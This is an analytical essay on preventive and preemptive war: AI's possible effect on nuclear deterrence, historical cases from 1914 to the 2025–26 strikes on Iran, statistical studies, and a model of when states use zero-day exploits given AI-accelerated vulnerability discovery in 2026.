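There is also some evidence that weapons are getting harder to hide and protect, even without a breakthrough in AI. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws this conclusion from recent Israeli and Ukrainian strikes on strategic forces. But the targets were expensive weapons without hardened shelters, which are much easier to hit than a submarine at sea.

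### What if leaders only believe it?

Leaders may act on a fear that Fearon and Geist would consider unfounded. Pimpale expects governments to respond long before anyone has built the satellites and interceptors. If they think AI will weaken their nuclear deterrent, they have reason to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing when sensors detect an attack, before the first warhead lands. Launch on warning protects weapons that might not survive an attack, but it makes a false alarm like Schelling's seagull more dangerous.

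China may already be moving toward launch on warning. Gebara (2026) told Congress that Chinese policy was shifting that way and that China had probably loaded more than 100 missile silos. CSIS finds a consistent concern with survivability in Chinese writings and deployments, although silos offer poor protection against a disarming strike. This suggests that nuclear powers do prepare to launch sooner when they are worried, but it isn't evidence that AI is the cause of China's worry.

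Leaders have misjudged a rival's strength before. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how Americans in the 1950s wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. A rival's AI is even harder to assess than its bomber fleet. Leaders may also have less time to think. The same article says they have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to respond to a nuclear attack, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten.

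Schelling's rule helps show how much a mistaken belief could matter. Suppose that peace is worth 0, being surprised is worth −100, and striking first limits the damage to 90, whether or not the rival was about to attack. A mistaken strike then loses 90, while a strike that preempts a real attack saves only 10, so a government would have to be more than 90% sure that an attack was coming. If AI reduced the damage from retaliation to 20, the threshold would fall to 20%. Striking first would still do the government considerable harm and would be a terrible idea in peacetime, but in a crisis a government might easily put the chance of an attack above 20%. The calculation would be the same whether AI had really reduced the damage or the government only believed it had.

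Fearon's conclusion in Kreps and colleagues is compatible with this. He thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely because few leaders would see enough benefit to justify the risk. He worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis or at the start of a war, and the only remedy he sees is making second-strike forces more robust.

Horowitz adds that confidence in these forces should also affect how states use AI. A government that is sure its weapons would survive an attack can wait for better information, but a less confident one may automate its early warning to save time. Such a system would have to learn from simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones, and its operators might trust it too much to dismiss a false alarm as Petrov did. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when people overestimate a new system, and to shrink as they learn its limits. He stresses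 that there is still little evidence, because states have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems.

### Doubt about one's own systems

In a 2025 essay, Fearon points out that secret access to a rival's military computers may make attack less tempting when both sides have it. A commander planning a complex operation cannot be sure that his communications, sensors and weapons are free of enemy tampering. If something fails in an exercise, he may not know whether an intruder or an ordinary fault caused it. Fearon thinks this mutual doubt could be a mild force for peace, because it makes starting any large operation riskier.

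The doubt is less helpful when it concerns a government's own ability to retaliate. A government that suspects its launch orders might not get through has a reason to send them early, or to let local commanders decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union seems to have prepared for this problem with a system called Perimeter. According to most accounts that Horowitz cites, Perimeter would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff.

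The calming effect also depends on both sides being about equally vulnerable. Suppose AI let one country find and remove every intruder from its own systems while it could still disable its rival's communications and targeting. Fearon thinks this could greatly strengthen that country's conventional forces for a short time, though he does not know whether the scenario is realistic or whether the rival would notice in advance. The advantage would probably not last, since the rival could use similar AI to clean up its own networks. The country would then have both reasons to hurry, because striking first would bring a real advantage that it would lose by waiting.

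## How often have states attacked because time was against them?

### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

In 1914 Russia was carrying out a rearmament programme that would enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917, and building railways that would bring those troops to the German border faster. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later said that Moltke had urged him in the spring of 1914 to aim for an early war while Germany could still win it.

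Historians mostly accept this evidence but disagree about what it explains. Fritz Fischer, whose books started the modern debate in the 1960s, argued that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe. If so, Russia's timetable explains only the timing of the war. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that German leaders went to war because they feared Russia, and that they deliberately steered the July crisis toward war. Others think German leaders hoped for a short war between Austria and Serbia, and gambled wrongly that Russia would stay out.

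In 1905, when Russia had just lost a war against Japan and was facing a revolution, Germany passed up a chance to attack at much less risk than in 1914. A window of opportunity was evidently not enough by itself. By 1914 German leaders had come to believe that they could not match Russia's growth and that their Austrian ally was failing. Fear of decline probably explains why they accepted the risk of a large war that summer, but not everything they hoped to gain from one.

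Japan's window in 1941 was much shorter. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off its oil. Japan had been buying about 80% of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last two years at most. The United States was also building a much larger navy. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's size in 1941 to 30% in 1944. Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly get worse without an operation that was itself dangerous.

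Japan was a follower with little hope of winning a long war. Its leaders attacked because the alternative, as they saw it, was to give up their conquests in China and depend on American goodwill. They hoped that the United States would settle after some early defeats. The embargo was meant to restrain them, but it gave them a deadline, because their navy would run out of oil. American export controls on AI chips could have a similar effect, though chips, unlike oil, are not used up, so a country that cannot buy new ones still has its old ones.

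### Israel's strikes on reactors

Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981, before Iraq had started it up. Bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material, so the start-up was a deadline for Israel. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes two earlier attempts to deal with Iraq's programme. Israel suggested joint strikes to Iran in 1977, but Iran was not interested. In 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian jets attacked Osiraq and did only minor damage. The 1981 raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

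Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid on Iraq's reactor, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. But France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use only, and it was under international safeguards, so Iraq would have found it hard to make bomb material there. After the raid, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, some nuclear facilities escaped, partly because the Americans did not know they existed or where they were. Scholars still dispute whether the raid mattered more for stopping Iraq from using the reactor to build a bomb or for pushing it toward a method that was harder to detect.

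Israel's 2007 strike on Syria was a clearer success. North Korea was helping Syria build a reactor at al Kibar, and the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to destroy it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but that bombing a country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel then destroyed the reactor alone. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide what it had been building, and few foreign leaders complained.

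Peacetime attacks on nuclear programs have generally caused modest delays. Wartime raids have been less effective, because attackers often missed their targets or did not know where to aim. Peacetime strikes have worked best when the country attacked was still far from having a bomb, which is also when they are hardest to justify under international law.

### How much time did the attacks on Iran buy?

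Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day war in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's uranium enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never visited.

American intelligence agencies had estimated that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. After the war they raised this to between nine months and a year, according to sources in the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, so the attacks added about six months. The estimate is how long Iran would need if it tried, so passing time alone does not shorten the delay. The agencies had not changed their estimate by May 2026, which suggests that Iran had not spent the intervening months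 rushing to build a bomb.

By then the two countries had attacked Iran again, starting on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Fortune's *U.S. intel assessment Iran regime change was unlikely* (2026) reports that American leaders sometimes said they had to set back Iran's nuclear programme, a preventive reason, and sometimes that they had to stop a missile attack, a preemptive one. The new war did not lengthen the estimate. American forces mostly attacked conventional targets, and few nuclear sites remained that they could destroy easily and safely.

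Iran also probably still has its most important nuclear asset, about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which would be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that between 265 and 287 kg may be buried at Isfahan. Iran keeps most of the material in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so if it can get into the tunnels, it could move the cylinders without large vehicles.

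The 2025 attacks slowed Iran's nuclear programme but also made it harder to tell by how much, because nobody outside Iran can check. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit the new Isfahan plant on the day the attacks began. In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran refuses to discuss renewed inspections while the United States is threatening further attacks.

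Experts read the result differently. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the same institute, told Reuters, which the Miami Herald cites, that Israel's killing of Iranian scientists may have destroyed practical know-how, which could make the real delay longer. The Iran specialist Ellie Geranmayeh thinks the capability is "largely still there". Ephraim Asculai, interviewed in *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), believes the delay was significant but that Iran has what it needs to rebuild.

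During the war, Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about 20% of the world's oil. A truce in April did not hold. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that in July American analysts thought the strikes then under way were unlikely to soften Iran's demands. By late August, the war was running down American military stocks, according to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026). Fuhrmann had warned more than a decade earlier that Iran might close the strait, and that it had too many nuclear sites for a repeat of Osiraq. A six-month delay is little to gain from a war this damaging, unless the attackers can keep renewing the delay or the war changes what Iran's leaders want.

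### When leaders held back

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before losing its atomic monopoly. *Historical Trends on Preemption* concludes that the country never seriously considered preventive war, and that the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars.

Trachtenberg's research makes the first of these claims hard to accept. Officials discussed preventive war for years, sometimes in public. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". A few days later General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. The White House disowned Matthews, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the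 option of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had a large thermonuclear arsenal. President Eisenhower rejected the option, and official policy soon ruled out preventive war.

Moral aversion may well have mattered, but the military prospects were also poor. The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947. In 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to force a surrender or stop the Red Army from advancing into western Europe. By the time the United States had enough atomic weapons to do much more, the Soviet Union also had atomic weapons.

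Trachtenberg also found that the shifting balance affected decisions short of war, which a count of wars alone would miss. American officials were cautious in 1950 and 1951 because they felt weak and wanted time to rearm. They became more willing to threaten escalation in Korea once the new weapons arrived.

China's nuclear programme presented a smaller problem, and President Kennedy seriously considered attacking it. The options Fuhrmann lists include tactical nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 an American envoy, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Some American analysts argued that a Chinese bomb would not change much, since China would still be far weaker than the United States. Fuhrmann adds that officials thought the military consequences of an attack would be too severe. In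 September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the next month.

The Americans had also wrongly expected China to use plutonium. The bomb contained enriched uranium, so an attack on the suspected plutonium plant might have changed nothing. The worst fears about a nuclear China did not come true, and Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test.

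The Soviet Union considered attacking the same programme in 1969, after deadly clashes on its border with China. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react, and got no encouragement. By then China had a few nuclear weapons and could have drawn the Soviet army into a long war. The two governments opened talks that autumn.

Other attacks nearly happened. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States prepared for a possible strike on North Korea. William Perry, then defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war", but the two countries reached a deal that froze North Korea's nuclear programme for several years.

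### What the counts show

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980 to find those that were mainly preemptive. He found three, or less than 5%: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War in 1967. He thought that other motives contributed even to these. One of his explanations for the low number is that striking first hurts a country politically by making it look like the aggressor.

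*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gets a much larger number because it counts both kinds. Its best estimate is that 29% of the 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19–33% depending on the coding rules. The share rises from 15–18% in the years up to 1900 to 30–39% after 1945.

In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow studied periods when states had a temporary advantage, whether or not they went to war. Many Americans feared at the time that the Soviet Union would exploit a temporary lead in missiles, and Lebow asked whether states had behaved that way in the past. He found that they often let good opportunities pass. He compared cases in depth, so he does not estimate how often states attacked.

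Levy and Copeland think preventive motives are common. Levy notes that historians have found "better now than later" reasoning behind many decisions for war. Copeland examines major wars from ancient Greece to 1939 and several Cold War crises, and concludes that the state responsible is typically a dominant military power that expects a deep and unavoidable decline. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, consider large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare, which would limit how often a state faces that kind of decline.

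To estimate what leaders expected, Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's future strength. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, another state became more likely to start one against it. This is the most direct statistical support for the theory, although a forecast that researchers made decades later is only a proxy for what leaders believed.

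Nuclear programmes offer a narrower test. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. This was more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. The coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the effect is very unlikely to be chance but its size is uncertain. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the original code on the original data and got the same coefficient, but this does not test how the original study classified the cases.

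Sobek, Foster and Robison also find that nuclear weapons programmes make armed conflict more likely, because rivals have reason to settle disputes by force before a programme is complete. Horschig, in *Turning a Blind Eye*, counts preventive attacks on such programmes from 1942 to 2023 and finds that they have become more frequent overall.

### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Reiter counts the First World War as preemptive, Copeland treats it as preventive, and a follower of Fischer might call it a war of conquest. The historian A. J. P. Taylor used the label "preventive" so broadly that in *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* (1954) he wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Many leaders who had other reasons to fight also worried about the future, so the total depends heavily on whether that worry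 has to be the main cause or just one of several.

Some counts omit small attacks because scholars usually require 1,000 battle deaths before they call a conflict a war. The Osiraq raid, perhaps the best-known preventive attack since 1945, killed eleven people. It is therefore left out of studies of wars, though studies of attacks on nuclear sites include it.

The choice of cases matters even more. Starting with wars and looking for preventive motives shows how many wars had such motives, but not how often a closing window leads to war. Suppose *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* is right that about 23 wars, or 29%, had preventive motives. That share is compatible with very different rates of attack. If leaders had seen 50 closing windows since Napoleon, they would have gone to war in nearly half of them, but if they had seen 1,000, they would have done so in about 2%.

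Nobody knows how many windows there have been, because most passed without an attack, and a government that never considers attacking leaves no war plans for historians to find. For example, Britain built a nuclear bomb in the early 1950s, and Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that the United States would have attacked British facilities to delay it. Fuhrmann and Kreps come closer to a full count by including attacks that leaders considered and dropped, but they can include only those that somebody wrote down. Bell and Johnson's forecasts don't depend on such records, because researchers can calculate them for states that never thought about war.

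Leaders can also attack because they wrongly believe time is against them. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to stop nuclear and other weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. A study that measured only real shifts in power would not count this war as preventive. Debs and Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, think such mistakes are most likely when preventive war works well, because a government that expects an easy success has less reason to wait for proof.

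### What separated action from restraint

The table compares seven cases in which a state attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered attacking one. The entries are rough judgements about how the situation looked to the potential attacker.

| Case | Earlier violence? | Main targets | Retaliation feared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, 1963–64 | Yes | Several, poorly known | Serious | No attack |
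| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Yes | Several | Serious, possibly nuclear | No attack |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Yes | One reactor | Limited | Attack |
| India and Pakistan, 1980s | Yes | One main plant | Serious | No attack |
| US and North Korea, 1994 | Yes | One main complex | Serious | No attack |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Yes | One reactor | Limited | Attack |
| Israel, US and Iran, 2025 | Yes | Several, some deeply buried | Less than before | Attack |

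All of these pairs had fought before, so a violent past seems to explain which programmes a state considers attacking, but not which ones it attacks. Having a single target helped Israel, but it was not enough to lead India, or the United States in 1994, to attack. Fear of retaliation best distinguishes the cases where states attacked from those where they held back. Iran was a much easier target in 2025 than it had been a decade earlier, because Israel had destroyed much of its air defence and badly weakened its ally Hezbollah.

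This appears to contradict Fuhrmann and Kreps, who find that the prospect of retaliation does not deter attacks and that international condemnation doesn't seem to either. Part of the explanation may be that their data set includes attacks that leaders only considered, so a government that planned an attack and then dropped it because it feared the consequences would still be in the data. The documents also give some support to the view that such fears restrained leaders. Indian officials feared that the world would condemn them, and Bush gave a similar reason for not bombing Syria. But politicians like to explain their restraint in flattering terms, and seven cases are too few to settle the question.

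The alternatives to attacking mattered too. The United States could contain the Soviet Union, live with a Chinese bomb and negotiate with North Korea. Japan's leaders could also have negotiated in 1941, but they found the terms intolerable. They feared the consequences of waiting so much that they attacked a much stronger country, so the prospect of a devastating war does not always prevent an attack.

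Potential attackers often looked for a partner and usually failed to find one. India approached Israel, the United States approached the Soviet Union about China, and the Soviet Union asked the United States for help against South Africa in the 1970s. None of these attacks happened. Only Israel went ahead alone, after Iran and later the United States had turned it down.

The record contains very little about attacks on countries that already have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann finds that leaders discussed several but carried out only one. In 1991 Iraq, already at war, fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor, but they landed nowhere near it.

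## Must software exploits be used before they expire?

A zero-day exploit can expire overnight, so its holder may not have the months or years that governments usually had when deciding whether to bomb a reactor. But some exploits last a decade, and a government that loses one can look for another, so it isn't obvious that the risk of expiry gives anyone a reason to attack.

### From discovery to patch

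A zero-day exploit starts when someone finds a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Before AI, turning the flaw into a working exploit took about 22 days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). The finder can then tell the maker, sell the exploit or keep it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, cite reports that the most valuable exploits sold for over $100,000 and that the US government was the biggest buyer. American officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to disclose and which to keep for offensive operations. Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that they will have to change this process because AI is about to uncover many more flaws.

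While a government stockpiles an exploit, someone else may find and report the same flaw, or the software's maker may remove it by chance in a routine update. Using the exploit adds the risk that the target will notice, but the exploit may still work for some time afterward. Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, point out that the target must first detect the attack, work out which flaw the attacker used, study the attacker's code, and then write and install a patch. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks, so a cyberweapon can work more than once, contrary to a common belief.

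A patch reveals the flaw, but the exploit still works against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Other attackers can also compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers have exploited, and 107 days to patch the others. The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years. A well-run military network might install a patch within days while a neglected factory takes a year, so the same exploit expires at different times against different targets.

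### Getting in, staying in and finding new ways in

Intruders often use an exploit only to get into a system. Once inside, they can install hidden software or steal passwords, and may keep control after the target has patched the flaw. This lasting access is a separate advantage and usually takes longer to build. CIRSD, a think tank, published an article arguing that nobody can launch a sophisticated attack on a well-defended target within hours or even days unless they have already broken in. A government that wants to be able to shut down a rival's data centre during a crisis therefore has to prepare in peacetime.

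How long intruders need to stay hidden depends on their purpose. *The 4th in the 5th*, an analysis of timing in cyber operations by the security company Recorded Future, says that economic spies want a quick return, while intruders who break into civilian infrastructure to prepare for a future war need to stay hidden for a very long time.

The ability to find new exploits can outlast both a government's stockpiled exploits and the network access they provide. It depends on skilled people, their tools and, increasingly, AI models. A government with this ability can lose its whole stockpile and build another, although the new exploits will not immediately restore its access to a particular network.

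### When is it worth waiting?

Axelrod and Iliev model the choice between using an exploit now and saving it. The amount the holder could gain by using it, which they call the stakes, can change from year to year. The holder knows this year's stakes but only the odds of future ones. A war next year might make the exploit far more valuable, but the exploit might have expired by then.

Persistence, P, is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if the holder does not use it. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder does use it. The discount factor, w, is the present value of a gain of 1 a year from now, so w = 0.9 means that next year's gains count for 90% as much as this year's. (Axelrod and Iliev call w the discount rate, but it is not the same as r in the model of preventive war.)

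Let V be what the exploit is worth to its holder at the start of a year, before it learns the stakes. If it uses the exploit, it gains s now and keeps an expected future value of wSV. If it waits, it keeps wPV. It should use the exploit when s + wSV is greater than wPV, which means when the stakes exceed

T = wV(P − S).

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The holder then waits with probability T, and when it does use the exploit it gains (1 + T)/2 on average. This gives

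V = (1 − T)[(1 + T)/2 + wSV] + T·wPV,

and substituting T for wV(P − S) simplifies it to

V = (1 + T²) / (2(1 − wS)).

Solving the equations for T and V together, with w = 0.9 and S = 0.5, gives these results for a durable exploit and a fragile one.

| | P = 0.9 | P = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the exploit, V | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for using it, T | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Chance that the stakes exceed T in any year | 63% | 92% |
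| Expected loss from expiry during a year's wait, w(1 − P)V | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Cutting persistence by a third makes the exploit only slightly less valuable, but its holder becomes willing to use it even when very little is at stake. A stealthier exploit, which is more likely to survive being used, is worth more, but its holder has less reason to save it, so the threshold for using it falls.

The threshold rises when rare events matter much more than ordinary ones. A criminal who steals credit card numbers gains about the same every week and has little reason to wait, but a government may want to save its best exploits for a war. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn against judging one's own vulnerability by the attacks seen in quiet times.

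T cannot fall below zero, because using an exploit never makes it more likely to survive. The stakes must also include the costs of an attack, such as retaliation or damage to useful international norms. So the risk of expiry removes a reason to save the exploit for later, but it cannot justify an attack that would otherwise leave the attacker worse off.

There is an exception if losing the exploit would leave its holder weaker in a future war. In the earlier example of preventive war, the declining state preferred to fight if its chance of winning was falling by more than 2.5 percentage points a year. For the loss of one exploit to cause a fall that fast, the exploit would have to add about 24 points to the chance of winning if P is 0.9, but only about 5 if P is 0.6. Even five points is a lot to expect from one software flaw, though it is more plausible for a set of exploits that would blind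 a rival's air defences.

### Does the model fit real decisions?

Axelrod and Iliev's best example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It relied on four zero-day exploits, and losing any of them might have stopped it from working. Its designers hid it carefully, and it avoided detection for 17 months. Low persistence, high stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and Stuxnet was used early. Axelrod and Iliev think it delayed Iran's programme by only about six months.

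They think China was wrong to halt exports of rare-earth materials to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. China supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports at the time, and its hold on the market could have lasted for years. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Using the advantage was the main thing that made it perishable, so China had good reason to save it for something more important.

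These cases are a weak test of the model, because Axelrod and Iliev had to estimate persistence and stealth after seeing what the governments did. When they discuss everyday Chinese cyber espionage, for instance, they suggest that China may have expected its exploits to expire soon or to survive being used, either of which would explain why it did not wait.

### How long did exploits last before AI?

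For their 2017 RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day flaws obtained from a group of vulnerability researchers. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. Ablon and Bogart estimated that the chance of someone else finding the same flaw was about 5.7% a year.

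If flaws disappeared at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would imply a half-life of almost five years and a persistence of about 0.87. A government with one such exploit could be patient. A weapon that needed four such exploits, as Stuxnet did, would have only about a 56% chance of still working a year later, assuming the flaws disappeared independently.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more frequent rediscovery. In their data, 12.7% of the flaws had more than one finder, compared with earlier estimates of 1% to 9%. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for its Android phone software. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in those two products came within a month of the original disclosure.

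The two studies lead to different advice. Ablon and Bogart thought that keeping a flaw secret could be reasonable, since disclosing it protects few people if nobody else is likely to find it. Herr and his co-authors wanted policymakers to look harder at the drawbacks of secrecy. Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. Herr's team studied flaws that people had reported to software makers. Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection, and skilled researchers may have chosen flaws for it that others were unlikely to find.

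Some cyberweapons last much longer than others. In *A Matter of Time*, the political scientist Max Smeets argues that a cyberweapon's lifespan depends on the kind of flaw it exploits, the access it needs and its payload, the code that does the damage or the spying. It also depends on who is attacking and who is defending. For example, a target that rarely updates its computers gives the attacker more time.

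Smeets thinks this short life benefits great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing what they lose. He also suggests it may help explain why states have used cyberweapons much less than tools for cyber espionage. A spy can use an exploit immediately, but a general who plans a war around one may find that it no longer works when the war begins. So a short life might discourage states from relying on cyberweapons rather than push them to attack early.

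### What did AI change in 2026?

People are now finding flaws much faster, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes a measurable change in the pace to AI. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 flaws in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's (2026) report on that research for The Record. The year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). Microsoft's October patch release alone covered more than 1,400 flaws, again breaking the company's record (Poireault).

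Most of these flaws would never have interested a spy agency, but AI seems to be good at finding the dangerous ones. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI discovered would let an attacker remotely run code on someone else's computer.

Finding flaws helps defenders only if software makers fix them, and Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, is pressing them to do so faster. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reports that Project Zero will publish the details of a flaw 90 days after telling the maker about it, even if no patch exists, and will cut this deadline to 30 days in 2028. This may speed up patching, but attackers will also learn about some flaws before a patch exists.

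Attackers move quickly once a flaw is public. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that the security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity in the third quarter of 2026. Attackers started using them an average of three days after disclosure. If organisations patched at a steady rate with a median of 87 days, only about 2% of them would be protected against a flaw by the third day.

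Individual attacks show how AI shortens the process. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, describes a campaign in which one person directed a few hundred AI agents against a print-management program. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and broke into their first victim less than four hours after starting work. The campaign used a cheap model that anyone could download, and eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries.

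Attackers may not need a public announcement to exploit a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the patch was available, after he told them roughly what a rumoured flaw was about. Programmers often keep a flaw quiet while they prepare a fix, and this practice becomes much riskier if one careless hint is enough for an attacker to find the exploit.

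There is less evidence that attackers are using AI to find new zero-day flaws. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025, but Greig reports that they attribute the rise mainly to faster use of dangerous known flaws. TechInformed reports that Google counted 78 zero-days used by attackers in 2024 and 90 in 2025, within the range of the previous five years. In 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which its researchers believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit.

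Rapid7 found that AI had an operational role in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked. In Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026), a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck says that AI has so far helped people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. But all these counts miss undetected attacks, and a government's best exploits are the least likely to appear in them. No study has yet repeated Ablon and Bogart's measurements on exploits that governments or their suppliers hold today.

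### Faster expiry and cheaper replacements

Axelrod and Iliev expected that more effort to find flaws would make each exploit less persistent, because somebody else would be more likely to discover the same flaw. Holders would then use their exploits sooner and for lower stakes. AI greatly increases that effort, so their reasoning suggests that governments should now be less patient.

But AI also helps governments find replacements. Suppose that the holder can always get a new exploit for a price k that is lower than V. Losing the old one then costs it only k, so the threshold becomes

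T = wk(P − S).

If k is 0.1 and the other numbers are the same as for the fragile exploit above, T falls from 0.08 to 0.009, and the expected loss from expiry during a year's wait falls from 0.33 to 0.036. The government would use its exploits even more freely because it could easily replace them, but it would also lose much less by waiting. It would have no reason to time a risky attack around the life of any one exploit.

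This should mean more hacking for small stakes but less pressure to begin a major attack before an exploit expires. Whether frequent hacking leads to wider conflict is a separate question.

The leader in AI may benefit most from being able to replace exploits easily. A patch protects everyone who installs it, so a government with weak AI can lose its exploits as quickly as one with strong AI, but take longer to find new ones. If it could not replace them at all, it would still expect to lose 0.33 by waiting a year, about nine times as much as a rival that could replace them easily. The downloadable model in Ezra and Zhang's example suggests that followers will not be helpless, though that campaign used known flaws, and finding new ones in well-defended software is harder.

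A large existing stockpile could also lose value suddenly. With a persistence of 0.87, a government that holds 100 exploits would expect to lose 13 in a year. If persistence fell to 0.6, the government would expect to lose 40 and might hurry to use its old exploits, probably for espionage, before replacements were ready. This pressure would ease once the replacements arrived.

Replacements will stay cheap only if enough flaws remain to be found. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) raises the possibility that defenders will use AI to remove too many of them. Axelrod and Iliev thought the supply was renewable, because makers keep adding features and releasing new versions. They cite over 400 serious problems found in Firefox and more than 800 in Chrome in three years. There is no sign in the record monthly totals of 2026 that flaws are running out.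 If they did run out, the remaining exploits would be expensive to replace but might also last longer, since they would depend on flaws that AI had failed to find.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a broader analysis, likewise rejects a single answer about who gains. It lists 44 ways in which AI might change cyber conflict, some of which would help attackers and others defenders.

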